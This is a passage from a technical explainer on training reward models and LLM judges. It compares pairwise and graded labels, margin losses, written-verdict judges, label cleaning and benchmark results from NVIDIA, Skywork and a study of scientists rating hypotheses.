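A developer can also use the grades only to pick the better response in each pair, instead of training the model to predict them. The resulting labels can train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and any offset shared by both grades cancels out. However, the size of the difference is lost, so grades of 1 and 5 produce the same label as grades of 2 and 3.

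Adding a margin to the loss can restore the size of the rating gap. According to Lee and colleagues, UltraFeedback's developers built pairs from GPT-4's ratings and trained their reward model on them with a margin-adjusted Bradley–Terry loss. If the margin equals the rating gap and the two rewards are equal, the slope of the loss is −0.98 for a pair graded 1 and 5 and −0.73 for a pair graded 2 and 3, compared with −0.50 for a pair with no margin.

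Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether pairing helps. Lee and colleagues cite one study in which training on pairs gave better mathematical reasoning than regression on the original values, and another in which it ranked speech recordings by quality more accurately. In tests on Atari games, neither method consistently led to higher scores.

Bao and colleagues provide a larger example with human ratings. They turned each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into pairs, so every comparison involved one person judging ideas about one paper. Strict and generous scientists could then contribute equally useful labels. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B with a margin proportional to the rating gap and separate outputs for novelty, feasibility and probability.

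Five ranked hypotheses make ten pairs, but the researchers trained only on the four pairs of neighbours, which determine the order of the other six. Training on all ten caused severe overfitting, with about 90% accuracy on the training data and less than 60% on the test data. Expanding grades into every possible pair therefore adds many training examples but hardly any information.

The best biology model picked the higher-rated hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Bao and colleagues found that one conference reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61% of the time. Those reviewers were judging papers rather than hypotheses, so 61% is only a rough guide to what a model can achieve.

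The researchers also tested something close to an auxiliary loss by comparing a model trained on all three qualities with models trained on one quality each. The table shows how many percentage points the joint model gained or lost on each quality.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −1.3 | −0.4 | −5.3 |
| Chemistry | −3.4 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| Medicine | +0.4 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
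| Social science | +0.1 | −1.6 | +1.0 |

The twelve differences average almost exactly zero, so Bao and colleagues' conclusion that joint training did no harm is fair on average. But in biology, which supplied 68% of the papers, the joint model did worse on all three qualities. Training on the other qualities clearly didn't improve accuracy in general, perhaps because the qualities had too little in common. A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

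Comparisons derived from grades also seem to be worse than comparisons that annotators make directly. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained language models on each kind with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons to adjust the policy without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges responses and the score corrects for length, the policy trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted grades scored 32.6, a gap of more than three standard errors. The starting model scored 38.1, so training on converted grades made it worse. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, direct comparisons gave 52.8 and converted grades 47.7, both below the starting model's 55.7.

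### Judges that write out a verdict

A language model can read two responses, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and name a winner instead of outputting a number. NVIDIA trained such a judge from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using its annotators' written reasons for their preferences.

| What the judge learned to write | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict, up to three per pair | 88.1 |
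| The same, with one explanation per pair | 86.1 |
| The same as the first row, without also showing each pair in reverse order | 86.8 |
| A one-sentence verdict | 88.4 |
| Only the name of the better response | 90.0 |

Without this training, the Llama model scored 84.0 as a judge. Training it to predict only the winner raised its score by 6 points, while training it on the full explanations raised it by 4.1. The annotators wrote freely, averaging about 100 words, so their explanations may have been too varied to learn from some 6,600 examples. Every version scored below the plain Bradley–Terry model's 91.5, and those that write an explanation first take much longer to run.

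This ranking doesn't hold for every task. In a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues report that in some reasoning tasks, models that write a critique typically outperform scalar reward models built on the same language model, especially when choosing the best of several answers. A written critique can check a solution step by step, which a model doesn't learn to do from annotators' general impressions of chat responses.

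Whether a judge grades or compares can affect its accuracy considerably. Bao and colleagues had three models judge pairs of hypotheses both ways. When the models graded, the researchers counted the hypothesis with the higher grade as the winner.

| Judge and method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, grading | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing | 61% | 59% | 61% |
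| DeepSeek R1, grading | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, comparing | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, grading | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing | 53% | 58% | 60% |

Comparing hypotheses was more accurate than grading them in all nine cases. The judges gave nearly every hypothesis a grade in the upper middle of the scale, which probably left many pairs tied. If ties counted as errors, that would explain grading accuracies well below 50%. However, the judges' answers in the comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

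These models graded and compared without any training on the scientists' ratings, and NVIDIA trained its judge only on comparisons. Neither experiment therefore shows whether training one judge on both tasks improves its verdicts. A fair test would compare such a judge with one trained only on comparisons, using datasets that cost the same to collect, since any extra training data might help.

### More or cleaner comparisons

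The money for grades could instead pay for better comparisons. NVIDIA filtered its comparisons much as it had its grades, dropping the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest labels differed widely. When Wang and colleagues put those pairs back, their combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the labels instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. Cleaning the comparisons therefore added 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 from training on grades first. Both gains are small enough that chance may have affected them, but they suggest that label quality deserves at least as much attention as the choice of loss.

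This cleaning is expensive because three to five people must read each pair. The same budget would buy three to five times as many comparisons with one label each, an option that NVIDIA didn't test. Grades could make cleaning cheaper, because a developer could ask a second person to check only the pairs in which an annotator preferred the response they graded worse on every quality. This would correct the comparisons before training, and would work even if the grade loss had no effect.

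A reward model can score well on benchmarks without outputting grades. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gives each response a single score, reached 93.8 on RewardBench, about the same as the 93.7 of an NVIDIA model more than twice its size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 also scores far higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench 2. These models also differ in their data and starting points, so we can't tell from the scores what effect adding grades would have had.

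Part of the older Skywork model's success may come from learning GPT-4's preferences. It beat NVIDIA's best model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard, but the lead came mainly from pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

| Chat Hard pairs | NVIDIA's best model | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, three subsets | 76.1 / 88.8 / 95.0 | 78.3 / 89.6 / 96.0 |
| GPT-4 labels, three subsets | 87.0 / 72.3 / 75.7 | 97.8 / 91.5 / 86.5 |

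Wang and colleagues point out that Skywork's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4. A developer who adds more model-judged comparisons may therefore raise a reward model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting people's preferences.

Comparisons also help most when they resemble the judgements the reward model will have to make. Bao and colleagues found that the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models they tested scored between 49% and 55% on the scientists' ratings, close to guessing. Even within science, more data was not always better. In biology, training on that field alone gave accuracy 5.5 points higher on novelty and 5.4 points higher on feasibility than training on all four fields. But in chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the papers, the model trained on all fields was more accurate than the chemistry-only model on every quality, by as much as 11.6 points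 on feasibility.
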